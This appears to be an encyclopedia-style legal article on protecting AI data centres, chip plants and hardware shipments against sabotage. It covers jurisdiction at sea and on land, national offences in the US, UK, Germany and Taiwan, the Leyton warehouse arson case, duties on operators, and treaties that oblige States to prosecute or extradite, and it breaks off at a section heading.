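# Legal protection of AI data centres, chip plants and hardware shipments against sabotage

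## What sabotage of AI hardware is, and which State's law applies where

The legal protection of AI hardware against sabotage consists of national and international rules that forbid damaging the machinery that artificial intelligence runs on and determine which State may stop, arrest and try whoever damages it. No single statute or treaty contains these rules. They come from ordinary criminal codes, treaties on terrorism, shipping and aviation, the law of the sea and, once fighting starts, the law of armed conflict (also known as international humanitarian law). Nearly all of them are older than the industry they now protect. Their first serious test on AI hardware came in 2026, when strikes hit data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia. The nearest precedents for damage at sea are the Finnish prosecutions over broken seabed cables.

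### What there is to protect

AI systems depend on data centres, which hold the computers that train and run them, and on chip fabrication plants, which make the processors for those computers. Both are *compute facilities*, a term that includes the power supply, cooling and network links they need to operate. *Hardware shipments* are chips, finished servers and chip-making machines moving between these buildings by sea, air or road.

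*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a study of how States compete over computing power, takes the cabinet as the smallest physical unit of AI. A cabinet has fixed dimensions, holds accelerators (the specialised chips that do the calculations), and draws a measurable amount of electricity and water. A data centre is a collection of such cabinets. The loss of a substation, a pumping station or a fibre link can leave every cabinet in the building idle but undamaged, so a saboteur does not need to get near a server to stop the data centre from working.

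Recovery is slow because, as the same study shows, many older data centres lack the wiring and plumbing for the newest cabinets, which use far more electricity than their predecessors and give off so much heat that they need liquid cooling. An operator who loses a modern hall therefore can't simply move the work into an old one. Power, water and accelerators also take different lengths of time to replace, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another, so the reopening date depends on whichever takes longest. The waits are longer still for a chip plant. A leading-edge plant costs upwards of ten billion dollars and takes years to build, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Losing a shipment does less harm, though the buyer has to find replacements in a market where the most advanced chips are scarce.

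### A word without a treaty definition

The word "sabotage" comes from labour disputes. *Sabotage in Law* (Articles of War, 2023), by the US Army lawyer John Tramazzo, traces it to the iron shoes, or *sabots*, that fixed French rails to their ties and that strikers destroyed in the early 1900s. It has never become a term of general international law. *Intelligence Wars* (Articles of War, 2026), by Ken Watkin, a former Judge Advocate General of the Canadian Forces, finds it in only two treaty provisions, Articles 5 and 68 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in wartime. Neither article defines the word. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 2025 commentary on the Convention, describes saboteurs as people who work clandestinely or under false pretences behind enemy lines to destroy or damage the enemy's property. This description does not cover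 someone who burns down a server hall in a country at peace.

National sabotage offences often cover more than destruction. Watkin points to American, British and Canadian statutes that also cover impairing or obstructing. He would like the wartime meaning to be just as wide. There is historical precedent for this, since the British and American services that organised sabotage in the Second World War taught slow work, misdirecting trains and neglecting maintenance as well as the use of explosives. For AI hardware that meaning seems too wide, because it would include a technician who was merely idle. A more workable meaning is deliberately damaging or disabling a facility, a cargo or a link. This covers switching off a pump as well as burning a server, but excludes accidents, spying and plain theft.

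Watkin also writes that international law does not prohibit sabotage. This is true of sabotage as a category, but an act of sabotage can still break other rules. For example, a government that burns a foreign data centre in peacetime breaks rules on sovereignty and the use of force. Because international law does not define sabotage, calling an act sabotage does not determine which law applies. That depends on what the person did, on whose behalf, and where.

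### Making law and enforcing it

A State has *jurisdiction to prescribe* when it may make its law apply to an act, even one committed abroad. It has *jurisdiction to enforce* when it may stop, search, arrest or seize. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga 2020), an entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law, adds a power to adjudicate, or try a case, and groups it with the power to prescribe. A State that holds a trial at home over something that happened abroad may annoy the other State, but it violates that State's sovereignty if it makes an arrest there.

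The leading authority on State jurisdiction is still the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. Turkey had put a French national on trial after a French and a Turkish ship collided on the high seas and Turkish nationals died. The Court found for Turkey by the casting vote of its President. It held that a State may not exercise its power in any form on another State's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it, but that States have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to conduct abroad. Kamminga accepts the first rule as current law but doubts the second, because in practice States look for a sufficient connection with the act rather than assuming that whatever is not prohibited is allowed. National courts have mostly done the same, using a list of permitted grounds like the one in Harvard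 Research's 1935 *Draft Convention on Jurisdiction with Respect to Crime*.

*Territory* is the strongest ground for jurisdiction. A State may punish what happens on its soil, including damage that someone causes from abroad, for example by shutting down a data centre's cooling plant over the internet.

*Effects* jurisdiction is a looser idea that covers conduct abroad with substantial consequences at home. Kamminga finds it mostly in commercial cases, especially competition law, and sees no general agreement on its content. Lott (2025), in *Conventional Jurisdictional Approaches to Protecting Submarine Cables and Pipelines*, would also apply it in criminal law, for cables that connect to the prosecuting State's territory. He notes that a Helsinki court accepted this in principle in October 2025.

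A State can apply its law on the basis of *nationality* to its own citizens, companies and ships wherever they are, and nobody seriously disputes this. The nationality of the victim is a weaker basis. States long disagreed over it, but according to Kamminga there is now little opposition to using it for one category of offences, chiefly those in treaties on subjects such as terrorist bombings and torture. Arson against a company's property does not obviously belong in that category.

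*Protection of vital interests* covers foreign acts that threaten the State itself, such as coups, terrorism or forged currency. Kamminga considers the principle uncontested but its conditions ill-defined, which makes it especially hard to apply to AI hardware. A data centre abroad that runs a defence ministry's systems could reasonably count as a vital interest, but one that handles holiday bookings would be hard to count as one. A large commercial facility may well do both.

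Under the *universality* principle, any State can try a small set of crimes, regardless of where they were committed or the nationality of those involved: piracy, genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and torture. Burning a server hall is not one of these crimes, though an attack on one in wartime could be a war crime.

These grounds overlap, so several States can claim jurisdiction over the same fire. Kamminga warns against assuming that any of them automatically justifies jurisdiction, and observes that governments choose among them to suit their policies. The United States favours jurisdiction based on effects, which helps its commercial regulators, and dislikes universal jurisdiction, which could put its officials and soldiers before foreign courts. A ground of jurisdiction only permits a State to legislate, and a prosecutor also needs the legislation itself. Lott cites the English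 case *R v Keyn* (1876), which exposed a gap in criminal jurisdiction over foreign ships passing through English waters. Parliament closed the gap by statute two years later.

### From the port to outer space

On land, the same government usually holds both powers. At sea, they are divided between States to a degree that depends on the distance from the coast. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (the Law of the Sea Convention) measures its zones in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each) from a baseline that normally follows the low-water mark. Internal waters, including ports, lie on the landward side of the baseline. A foreign merchant ship at the quay is inside the territory of the *port State*, whose police may board it.

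The territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles from the baseline. The *coastal State* is sovereign there, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, meaning they may sail through if they do not prejudice its peace, good order or security. Passage is no longer innocent if the ship commits an act aimed at interfering with the coastal State's communications or other installations, and the coastal State may then take steps to prevent it. Under Article 27 of the Convention, the coastal State should make arrests aboard a passing ship only if the consequences of the crime extend to it, if the crime disturbs its peace or the good order of the territorial sea, if the ship's master or the flag State's consul asks for help, or if the matter is drug trafficking. Between 12 and 24 miles a State may claim a contiguous zone, but its extra powers there cover customs, tax, immigration and health,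 not sabotage.

The exclusive economic zone starts at the edge of the territorial sea and extends no more than 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres) from the baseline. The coastal State is not sovereign in this zone, but the treaty gives it specific rights over natural resources, energy from wind and water, and artificial islands and installations. Everyone else keeps the freedom to navigate and to lay cables. Article 58 of the treaty, as published on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental agreements, applies most of the high-seas rules to the zone so far as they are compatible with the coastal State's rights.

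The high seas begin beyond the economic zone, and no State may claim any part of them. Article 92 gives the *flag State*, the State in which a ship is registered, exclusive jurisdiction over the ship there, except where treaties provide otherwise. Article 110 allows a foreign warship to board a ship suspected of piracy, slave trading, unauthorised broadcasting, having no nationality, or using a false flag to hide that it shares the warship's nationality, but it does not list sabotage.

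Broadly similar rules apply in outer space. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, no State can claim any part of space, and the State that registered an object keeps jurisdiction over it in orbit. No treaty fixes the height at which space begins, but 100 kilometres is a common working figure.

### One fire in three places

Suppose first that a Canadian sets fire to an American company's server hall in Lisbon. Portugal can apply its criminal law because the fire is on its territory, and Canada can apply its own because the arsonist is Canadian. The United States has a weaker case. It could argue that the owner is American or that the hall ran something vital to American security, but Kamminga's doubts apply to both arguments. Only the Portuguese police may arrest the arsonist while he is in Portugal, and only the Canadian police may do so if he returns to Canada. American agents who seized him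 in either country without its permission would break the *Lotus* rule, even if they had a sound indictment.

If the hall were on a fixed platform 50 nautical miles off the Portuguese coast, it would be 38 miles beyond the territorial sea, and Portugal could not rely on sovereignty. It could instead rely on Article 60 of the Law of the Sea Convention, which gives the coastal State exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and over installations built for economic purposes in its exclusive economic zone. Lott writes that this seems to permit Portugal to punish people of any nationality who damage the platform, from ships under any flag, and he cites commentators who think the power includes enforcement. He admits that its exact scope remains somewhat unclear. In the *Arctic Sunrise* case, an arbitral tribunal that considered Russia's protection of a drilling platform insisted on due regard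 for the rights of other States. Portugal would still have a stronger legal position over the platform than over many of the cables on the seabed around it. Lott extends the platform's status to a cable that joins it to the shore, but not to a cable that joins two countries.

Portugal could therefore apply its criminal law to the man, provided that its parliament has extended the code that far, and could arrest him on the platform. It may also declare a safety zone of up to 500 metres around the platform. If he escapes from that zone on a foreign boat, Portuguese government ships may pursue it beyond the zone under the rules on hot pursuit. They must first give a stop signal that can be seen or heard from the boat, pursue it without interruption, and stop once it enters the territorial sea of its own State or a third State. Canada still has a claim to legislate, but it has no right to land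 police on the platform.

The final case is a hall on a Panamanian ship in the middle of the Atlantic, set on fire by a member of the crew. Panama and Canada can both legislate, Panama because the ship is Panamanian, but only Panama can arrest the arsonist or allow another State to do so. A nearby American frigate could offer to help put out the fire, but without Panama's consent it would have no right to board to detain anyone. The crime is not piracy, because Article 101 requires piracy on the high seas to involve an attack on another ship for private ends, and the arsonist burned the ship he was sailing on. If he had attacked it from a speedboat to extort money, any State's warship could have seized him.

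If the ship merely passes through Portugal's territorial sea on its way from one foreign port to another, the Portuguese police still may not board it over the fire, because Article 27 bars arrests for crimes committed before the ship entered those waters. If it calls at Rotterdam, the Netherlands becomes the port State, and its police can board with full enforcement powers. But it is far from clear that Dutch law covers a fire that a Canadian lit on a Panamanian ship a thousand miles away. Unless a treaty gives the Netherlands jurisdiction, the most it can do is hold him for a State that has jurisdiction and requests his extradition.

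### Who lit the fire

In all three places, the arsonist was acting for himself. If a foreign intelligence service sent him, the same criminal laws apply to him, subject to any immunity he can claim. A further body of law also applies to his employer, and how it applies depends on *attribution*, the test for treating one person's act as the act of a State.

In war, the ICRC regards sabotage against the enemy as lawful if the target is a military objective and the saboteurs respect the rules on methods and means of warfare. Soldiers who follow those rules in uniform have immunity from trial for the destruction. Tramazzo explains that combatants whom the enemy captures in disguise lose both this immunity and prisoner-of-war status, and the captor may try them under its ordinary criminal law. This holds even if the attack itself broke no rule of war. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting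 have no such immunity, and they may also lose their protection from attack.

| Who carries out the sabotage | Law that applies to the person | Law that applies to a State behind the act |
|---|---|---|
| Private person | Criminal law of any State with a ground of jurisdiction; treaties that oblige States to prosecute or extradite | None if the person acted alone, though the State where the facility stands may owe a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm |
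| Covert State agent in peacetime | The same criminal law and treaties, subject to any immunity | Rules on attribution, sovereignty, intervention and the use of force; the injured State may respond with countermeasures |
| Armed forces in an armed conflict | Law of armed conflict; also the captor's criminal law if the saboteur was in disguise | Law of armed conflict on targets and methods; separately, the UN Charter's rules on resorting to force |

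## National crimes of damaging data centres and chip plants

In most legal systems, prosecutors can charge a saboteur with three kinds of offence. *Ordinary damage and arson* offences protect property in general, and the prosecutor has to prove little beyond the damage and the accused's intention or recklessness. *Special sabotage offences* also require proof of a hostile purpose or sponsor, such as a wish to weaken national defence or a link to a foreign government. *Infrastructure offences* protect listed systems, such as power grids and telephone networks, whatever the attacker's reasons. Arson can carry as long a sentence as sabotage, and the defence has fewer elements to contest.

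### United States: five federal offences and one private data centre

Take a commercial AI data centre in Virginia that has its own substation and no government customers. Virginia's criminal law covers almost any deliberate damage to it, and state prosecutors handle most arson and vandalism in the United States. Federal prosecutors can charge only federal offences, most of which are in Title 18 of the United States Code. None of the five Title 18 provisions most likely to apply mentions data centres.

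| Provision of Title 18 | Conduct and intent | Maximum prison term | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 844(i), fire and explosives | Maliciously damaging, by fire or explosive, property used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce | 20 years, with a minimum of 5; 40 if someone is hurt; life or the death penalty if someone dies | No express rule |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(A), computers | Knowingly transmitting code or a command, and so intentionally damaging a "protected computer" without authorisation | Usually 10 years for a first serious offence; 20 for serious injury; life for a death | Includes computers abroad whose use affects US commerce |
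| Section 1366, energy facilities | Knowingly and wilfully damaging an energy facility, either by more than $100,000 or with a significant interruption of its work | 20 years; life if someone dies | No express rule |
| Section 1362, communications | Wilfully or maliciously damaging or disrupting communications systems that the US government operates or controls, or that serve military or civil defence | 10 years | No express rule |
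| Section 2155, national defence | Wilfully damaging national-defence material, premises or utilities, with intent to harm or obstruct the national defence | 20 years; life if someone dies | No express rule |

Section 844(i), the federal arson statute, clearly covers a chip plant or a data centre that serves customers in other states, because both are used in interstate commerce. In *Jones v United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the section doesn't cover an owner-occupied home with no commercial use, but that exception wouldn't help someone who burned a data centre. The prosecutor doesn't have to show a political motive or any connection with defence.

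Section 1030 fits attacks made over a network. A "protected computer" is in practice almost any computer connected to the internet, and "damage" includes impairing the availability of a system. A command that stops the cooling controllers and forces the servers to shut down would therefore qualify even if it destroyed no equipment. But the offence requires a transmission, so it doesn't cover someone who enters the building and smashes the servers by hand.

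The other three provisions depend on what he damages. Section 1366 defines an energy facility as one involved in producing, storing, transmitting or distributing electricity or fuel. The utility's substation outside the fence qualifies, and the data centre's own substation and gas turbines probably do too. The server hall doesn't, because it only consumes power. Section 1362 protects the fibre lines into the building only if they carry military, civil-defence or government-controlled communications. Some commercial lines do, but the prosecutor would have to prove that these lines did.

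Section 2155, the peacetime sabotage offence, fits this data centre worst. The text in CounselStack's *Destruction of national-defense materials, national-defense premises, or national-defense utilities* requires both a target connected with national defence and an intent to injure, interfere with or obstruct that defence. The connection can be indirect, because the definitions in FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 2151* count privately run power and communications plants as "utilities" if they supply the armed forces or national-defence premises. A prosecutor could probably prove the connection if the Pentagon rented part of the Virginia hall, or if the building were a plant making chips for missiles.

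Intent would still be hard to prove. In *United States v Walli* (2015), a federal appeals court threw out the sabotage convictions of three peace activists who had cut through the fences of a nuclear-weapons plant in Tennessee and defaced a uranium storage building. The court held that they had not meant to impair the country's ability to wage war or defend itself, and that their actions were not practically certain to do so. Their convictions for damaging government property stood. Someone who burns a data centre out of fear of AI or anger at the centre's water use could raise the same defence to a section 2155 charge.

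A harsher version applies when the country is at war or in a declared national emergency. Section 2153, in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, carries up to 30 years in prison, and the prosecutor need only show that the accused had "reason to believe" his act might obstruct war or defence activities. Congress extended the section from war to emergencies in 1954. The section does not specify which kind of emergency qualifies, and presidents keep dozens in force at once, mostly to support sanctions. A defendant would surely argue that a sanctions emergency is not enough. The definition of "war material" in OpenJurist's *Title 18* is also broad and covers articles "suitable for" use in defence activities, which could include most advanced processors.

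Chip plants are also vulnerable to insiders who quietly alter the process so that the chips come out faulty. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Chapter 105—Sabotage* (2009) lists two offences of producing defective material, one for war material and one for national-defence material. Neither is much use if the faulty chips were meant for a commercial AI company.

This leaves a gap in federal law. If an intruder smashes the racks in a purely commercial hall, or opens the coolant valves by hand, none of the five provisions clearly applies, and Virginia would have to prosecute under state law. Federal law may not cover attacks abroad either, because American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has indicated otherwise. *United States v Bowman* (1922) made an exception for crimes against the government, so section 2155 might cover a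 defence facility overseas. For the American company's hall in Lisbon, a prosecutor would have to argue that the words "foreign commerce" in section 844(i) are enough to show that Congress meant it to apply abroad.

### The British sabotage offence

Until 2023 the United Kingdom had no general crime of sabotage. In *Sabotage*, a factsheet for the Bill that created one, the government accepted that the Criminal Damage Act 1971 and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 already covered similar conduct. It objected that Parliament had not drafted them with foreign States in mind and that no existing offence reflected the seriousness of acting for such a State. Both Acts still apply, and arson under the 1971 Act carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

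Under section 12 of the National Security Act 2023, in force since 20 December 2023, a person commits sabotage by damaging an asset, intentionally or recklessly, for a purpose prejudicial to the country's safety or interests. The person must have known that the purpose was prejudicial, or should reasonably have known it. The *foreign-power condition* must also be met. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and a prosecution in England and Wales needs the Attorney General's consent.

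The first two elements are very broad. An "asset" can be anything, tangible or not, including electronic systems and information. "Damage" includes interference and any loss of availability, function or reliability, even if temporary. Conduct includes omissions. The factsheet gives the example of a contractor at a nuclear company who, on a foreign power's instructions, fails to carry out safety procedures and causes a shutdown. A maintenance engineer at a data centre could commit the offence in the same way. An engineer who skipped procedures out of mere laziness would not meet the third and fourth elements.

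The factsheet names data centres among the things the offence should protect. It doesn't mention chip plants, but the word "asset" covers them. An attack on a hall that holds government data would clearly harm the country's "interests". The case would be harder if a foreign government burned a commercial AI company's hall to help its own industry catch up, because the prosecutor would have to treat economic damage as national damage. The Act's wording allows that reading but doesn't settle whether it is right. The government said that the "interests" test was not meant to catch legitimate protest.

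Section 31 sets out two ways to satisfy the foreign-power condition:

- The accused acts for or on behalf of a foreign power, and knows this or ought reasonably to know it from what else he knows. It is enough that the foreign power instigated, directed, funded or agreed to the conduct, even through intermediaries.
- The accused intends to benefit a foreign power. He need not have had any contact with it, and the prosecutor need not identify which power he had in mind.

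A "foreign power" can be a government, one of its agencies, an authority running part of a country or a governing political party, with an exception for some Irish parties. Rival companies and activist groups are not foreign powers. If one of them sends someone to burn a data centre without a foreign power's involvement, section 12 does not apply and prosecutors must rely on arson or criminal damage.

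Section 12 is unusually broad in that it applies wherever the conduct takes place and wherever the asset is. Under section 36, the nationality of an accused individual makes no difference. An English court could therefore try a foreign agent for burning a data hall in Lisbon that British hospitals depended on, if Britain obtained custody of him, by extradition if necessary. In Kamminga's terms, this is jurisdiction based on protecting vital interests.

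The Act also allows the police to step in before any damage occurs. Preparing an act of sabotage is an offence under section 18, also with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Under other sections, entering, inspecting or approaching a "prohibited place", or sending a drone over it, for a prejudicial purpose carries up to 14 years in prison, even without a link to a foreign power. A private building counts automatically if people use it to develop, produce or operate equipment or capabilities for the armed forces. That seems to include a plant making military chips and arguably a data centre running military software. Ministers can designate other sites after considering factors that fit a large AI data centre well, including the information processed there and the technology on the premises.

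### The Leyton warehouse fire

The best British guide to how a court would treat an arson attack on a data centre is the Central Criminal Court's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), a case about a warehouse fire. On the night of 20 March 2024, two men climbed into an industrial estate in Leyton, east London, poured petrol against two units and lit it. The companies there shipped goods to Ukraine, including humanitarian aid and equipment for the Starlink satellite internet service. Sixty firefighters attended, and total losses came to about £1.3 million, according to the remarks. Nobody was hurt, although a lorry driver fought the flames himself and there were flats five metres from the wall.

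The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation under the Russian leadership's direct control since the previous year, had commissioned the fire. Its recruiters had found Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer from Leicestershire, on the messaging service Telegram. Earl offered the job to Jake Reeves, who recruited a friend, Nii Mensah. Mensah brought in two more men, livestreamed the fire to Earl and soon afterwards began chasing him for payment. Wagner's contacts thought the work clumsy and apparently refused to pay in full. By then Earl and Reeves were planning to burn a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair and kidnap their owner, a Russian dissident.

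| Defendant | Part in events | Pleas and verdicts | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | Took the commission from Wagner | Guilty pleas to aggravated arson, preparatory conduct (section 18, for the Mayfair plot), drug dealing and possessing criminal property | 17 years in custody and 6 on licence; the arson accounts for 9 and 6 |
| Jake Reeves | Recruited Mensah | Guilty pleas to aggravated arson and agreeing to accept money from a foreign intelligence service (section 17) | 12 years in custody and 1 on licence; the arson accounts for 9 and 1 |
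| Nii Mensah | Recruited two others and filmed the fire | Guilty verdict on aggravated arson | 9 years in custody and 1 on licence |
| Jakeem Rose | Poured and lit the petrol | Guilty verdict on aggravated arson; guilty plea to carrying a knife | 8 years in custody and 1 on licence, plus 10 months for the knife |
| Ugnius Asmena | Found a driver and waited in the car | Guilty verdict on aggravated arson | 7 years in custody and 1 on licence |
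| Ashton Evans | Knew of the plans and told nobody | Guilty verdict on failing to disclose information about terrorist acts; guilty plea to drug dealing | 9 years in custody and 1 on licence |

The Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation* presents these as the first convictions under the 2023 Act for activity linked to a foreign state. Prosecutors used the Act to charge the Mayfair plot and Reeves's dealings with Wagner, but they charged the fire itself as aggravated arson, a 1971 offence of damaging property by fire while intending to endanger life or being reckless about it. Section 12 of the 2023 Act had been in force for three months at the time of the fire, and it appears to have fitted Earl, who knew whom he was working for. It would have been harder to apply to Reeves, Mensah, Rose and Asmena, because the prosecution accepted that they learned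 the purpose of the fire only afterwards. By using arson, which carries the same maximum sentence of life as section 12, the prosecution could put all five men on one charge without having to prove a link to Russia.

At sentencing, the judge, Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb, considered two aggravating factors related to Russia's involvement. The first was the foreign-power condition, which Parliament has made a mandatory aggravating factor for ordinary crimes too. It depends on what the offender knew or should have known, so it increased only Earl's sentence. The second was a "terrorist connection". The defence argued that this could not apply to men who did not know the purpose of the fire, but the judge disagreed. She compared them to a burglar paid to steal a locked case without asking what is inside. The crime is worse if the case holds medicine for someone gravely ill than if it holds a packed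 lunch, because the burglar chose to take it whatever it held. She therefore applied this factor to all five, but gave it less weight where the offender did not know the fire's purpose.

Hiring petty criminals online to burn a data centre will probably lead to a similar case, in which the people caught know little, the sponsor is abroad and the convictions are for arson. Two differences might matter. An isolated data centre with few staff has no flats five metres away, so the risk to life would be harder to prove, although the judge also counted the danger to people whose duty required them to attend. The data centre would also be worth far more. The court already treated £1.3 million as a very high level of damage, for which the guideline's starting point was six years. A judge can go higher, but the guideline has no separate band for a building worth a thousand times as much.

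Prosecutors showed the same caution about charging section 12 itself in later cases. *Belarusian national security suspect from Rutland in court over alleged arson plot* (Pennink, 2026) reported that police arrested a man on suspicion of sabotage under section 12, but that he was charged with conspiracy to commit arson. In September 2026, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man charged with assisting GRU Volunteer Corps* (2026), prosecutors charged another man with assisting a foreign intelligence service and preparing an act of sabotage under section 18. He has not been tried and is presumed innocent.

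A saboteur without a foreign sponsor can also face a terrorist-connection finding. On 12 June 2026 an English court sentenced Palestine Action activists who had damaged a defence firm's property. Verfassungsblog's *Palestine Action and the UK’s Expanded Terrorist-Connection Sentencing Regime* (2026) objects that a judge can make this finding after conviction, without a jury verdict on the point, even though it can alter release terms and bring long notification duties. The activists have asked for permission to appeal. Their lawyer, in Jewish News' *Palestine Action activists who damaged defence firm seek to challenge sentences*, argues that they wanted to destroy weapons and did not intend to influence the government or intimidate anyone. A person who wrecked AI servers to stop them running could make the same argument, so the outcome of any appeal matters for data centres too.

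### Germany and Taiwan

Germany has a cluster of chip plants around Dresden and many data centres around Frankfurt. As of 2025, section 306 of its Criminal Code punishes arson of another person's building, business premises or machinery with one to ten years in prison. Ordinary property damage carries at most two years. Section 303b, on computer sabotage, is more useful for protecting data centres than the American computer offence because it also covers physically destroying a data-processing system. It would clearly apply to a man who took an axe to servers in Frankfurt, although the US federal offences would not cover the same attack in Virginia. The maximum sentence is five years where the system is essential to a business and ten in especially serious cases, such as those causing very large losses.

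The German infrastructure offences are narrower. Section 316b protects public supplies of water, light, heat and power, as well as businesses vital to supplying the population, while section 317 protects public telecommunications installations. A data centre used to train AI models would be unlikely to qualify under either, though its grid connection might. Section 87 applies to people who prepare sabotage in Germany on instructions from abroad, if they intend to support efforts against the country's existence, security or constitutional principles. Its definition of sabotage includes disrupting a business important to the economy as a whole, which describes a leading chip plant better than almost any other factory. The maximum sentence under section 87 is only five years.

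German law treats a crime as committed in Germany if its result occurs there, so it covers a remote attack from abroad on a data centre in Frankfurt. It also applies to some crimes committed abroad against German victims, generally only if the act is a crime where it happened.

Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, punishes arson severely. Under Article 173 of its Criminal Code, setting fire to a building with people inside carries life imprisonment or at least seven years. Chip plants run day and night, so the article will nearly always apply to arson there. Setting fire to someone else's empty building carries three to ten years. The maximum penalties for damage by other means are much lower, at five years for destroying another person's building and two years for damaging other property, which would include a lithography machine worth hundreds of millions of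 dollars.

In 2023 Taiwan's legislature added offences to its statutes on electricity, water, telecommunications and other sectors to better protect critical infrastructure. The usual sentence is one to seven years in prison, or three to ten if the offender intended to endanger national security or social stability. These provisions protect chip plants indirectly, since the plants need power and very pure water to run. Taiwan also punishes economic espionage, which covers the taking of secrets about its core technologies, with up to 12 years in prison. An intruder who copies the recipe for a chip may therefore face a longer sentence than one who wrecks the machine that makes it, unless the damage is caused by arson.

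Taiwanese law covers crimes whose result occurs in Taiwan. It can also apply to a foreigner who commits a crime abroad against a Taiwanese victim, if the crime carries a minimum sentence of at least three years and is also punishable where it was committed. Arson at an overseas TSMC plant could meet that test, but smashing a machine there could not.

No national or US state law from 2025 or 2026 appears to create an offence solely for damaging data centres or chip plants. This conclusion is tentative for the US states, because many have critical-infrastructure statutes with long lists of protected sites, and a legislature can add data centres to such a list with a single line in a larger bill. A new offence would make the most difference in places like Virginia, where it could close the gap in federal law, and in Taiwan, where the penalty depends heavily on how the damage is done. It would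 add little in Britain, where an existing law already covers any asset and allows a life sentence.

### Duties on the companies that run the facilities

Governments also require operators of data centres and chip plants to secure their sites and report incidents. These rules penalise operators that fail to comply, but they don't make damaging a site a more serious crime.

The United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 (Kiteworks, *UK Cyber Security Bill*). The designation affects how the government plans for emergencies and supports the sector. It is not an element of arson or of the section 12 offence, so setting fire to a designated data centre is the same offence as it was before.

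The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose binding duties on data centre operators by extending the 2018 regulations on network and information systems. Operators would have to notify the communications regulator Ofcom, take proportionate security measures and report significant incidents. Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation* gives the thresholds as 1 megawatt for data centres that serve several customers and 10 megawatts for "enterprise" data centres that serve one organisation. Large AI halls draw far more than either figure, so the rules would apply even to a hall that an AI company kept for its own use.

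Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* reported that the Bill was still in the House of Commons and that royal assent was expected later in 2026. Even after assent, the duties would need secondary legislation and codes of practice to come into force. CMS's *UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* forecast a government consultation on these details in the summer or autumn of 2026, and Baker McKenzie's *UK Cyber Security Bill* (2026) forecast the full regime for 2028 at the earliest.

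The European Union covers the subject in two directives of 2022. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers physical threats, including sabotage, and requires member States to identify their critical entities in eleven sectors by July 2026. Digital infrastructure is one of the eleven, but the directive exempts that sector from its main duties on operators because the other directive, NIS2, already requires providers of data centre services to protect their network and information systems and the physical surroundings of those systems. NIS2's recitals exclude data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. An AI company that trains models in its own data centre in the EU may therefore fall outside the data centre rules, unless it also sells cloud services or falls under NIS2 for some other reason. In Britain, the same data centre would be regulated if it were above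 10 megawatts.

Chip plants get less attention in both systems. The British Bill does not list them, and the most likely way to cover one would be to designate it as a critical supplier to a regulated service. The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers eleven sectors, but manufacturing is not one of them. NIS2 does cover makers of computer and electronic products, including chip manufacturers, normally from medium size upwards. Its duties concern the computers that run the plant and the rooms that house them, so a manufacturer could comply and still have a poorly guarded gas store or a single unprotected water main. A saboteur could stop production by attacking either.

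## Treaties that oblige States to prosecute or extradite saboteurs

Making sabotage a crime under national law is of little use once the suspect has left the country. Suppose the Canadian who attacked the server hall in Lisbon flies to Brazil. Portuguese police can't arrest him there, and general international law doesn't require Brazil to hand him over or put him on trial. Some treaties impose that requirement, which lawyers call the *duty to prosecute or extradite* (*aut dedere aut judicare*). The duty covers only the crimes that the treaty defines and binds only the States that have joined it.

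No treaty obliges States to prosecute or extradite saboteurs in general. Treaties on attacks against ships and aircraft matter for chips in transit. For a data centre or chip plant, the closest treaty is the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings* (1997), which has about 170 parties, including Portugal, Canada and Brazil.

### From crime to courtroom

If the Canadian used a bomb, and if the hall is a kind of building that the Convention protects, Brazil's duty has four steps:

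1. *Criminalise.* Article 4 requires every party to make the bombing offence a crime in its own law, with penalties that reflect its gravity. Brazil should have done this long before the suspect landed.
2. *Establish jurisdiction.* Under Article 6 a party must apply its law to bombings on its territory, on its ships and aircraft, and by its nationals. It may add others, such as bombings that target its nationals abroad. It must also cover any suspect who is present on its territory and whom it does not extradite to a party with one of these links.
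3. *Detain.* Article 7 requires Brazil to investigate a report that the suspect is there and, if the circumstances warrant it, to take him into custody or otherwise make sure that he stays.
4. *Try or hand over.* Under Article 8, if Brazil does not extradite him, it must submit the case to its prosecutors "without exception whatsoever", even though the crime took place in Portugal.

Some countries have a standing rule that extends their criminal law to treaty crimes committed abroad. Section 6 of the German Criminal Code, for example, covers any act that a binding treaty obliges Germany to prosecute. Without such a rule, a State's courts may have no power to try a suspect in its custody, even if the State has joined the treaty.

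The last step requires a State to submit the case to its prosecutors, not to secure a conviction. Prosecutors decide as they would for any other grave offence, and may drop a case for lack of evidence. But the government can't just leave the suspect alone. In *Belgium v Senegal* (2012), the International Court of Justice considered a similar clause in the Convention against Torture, after Senegal had for years failed to prosecute Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad. The Court held that a State is obliged to prosecute but can release itself from that obligation by extraditing the suspect. The obligation to prosecute exists even if no other State has requested extradition.

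The Convention also makes extradition easier. A State that extradites only under a treaty may use the Convention as that treaty, and Article 11 forbids refusal on the ground that the bombing was a political offence. Someone who bombed a data centre to halt AI development could not avoid extradition by arguing that his motive was political. He could still resist extradition if there were substantial grounds for believing that the requesting State wanted to punish him for his political opinions.

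### What the Convention covers

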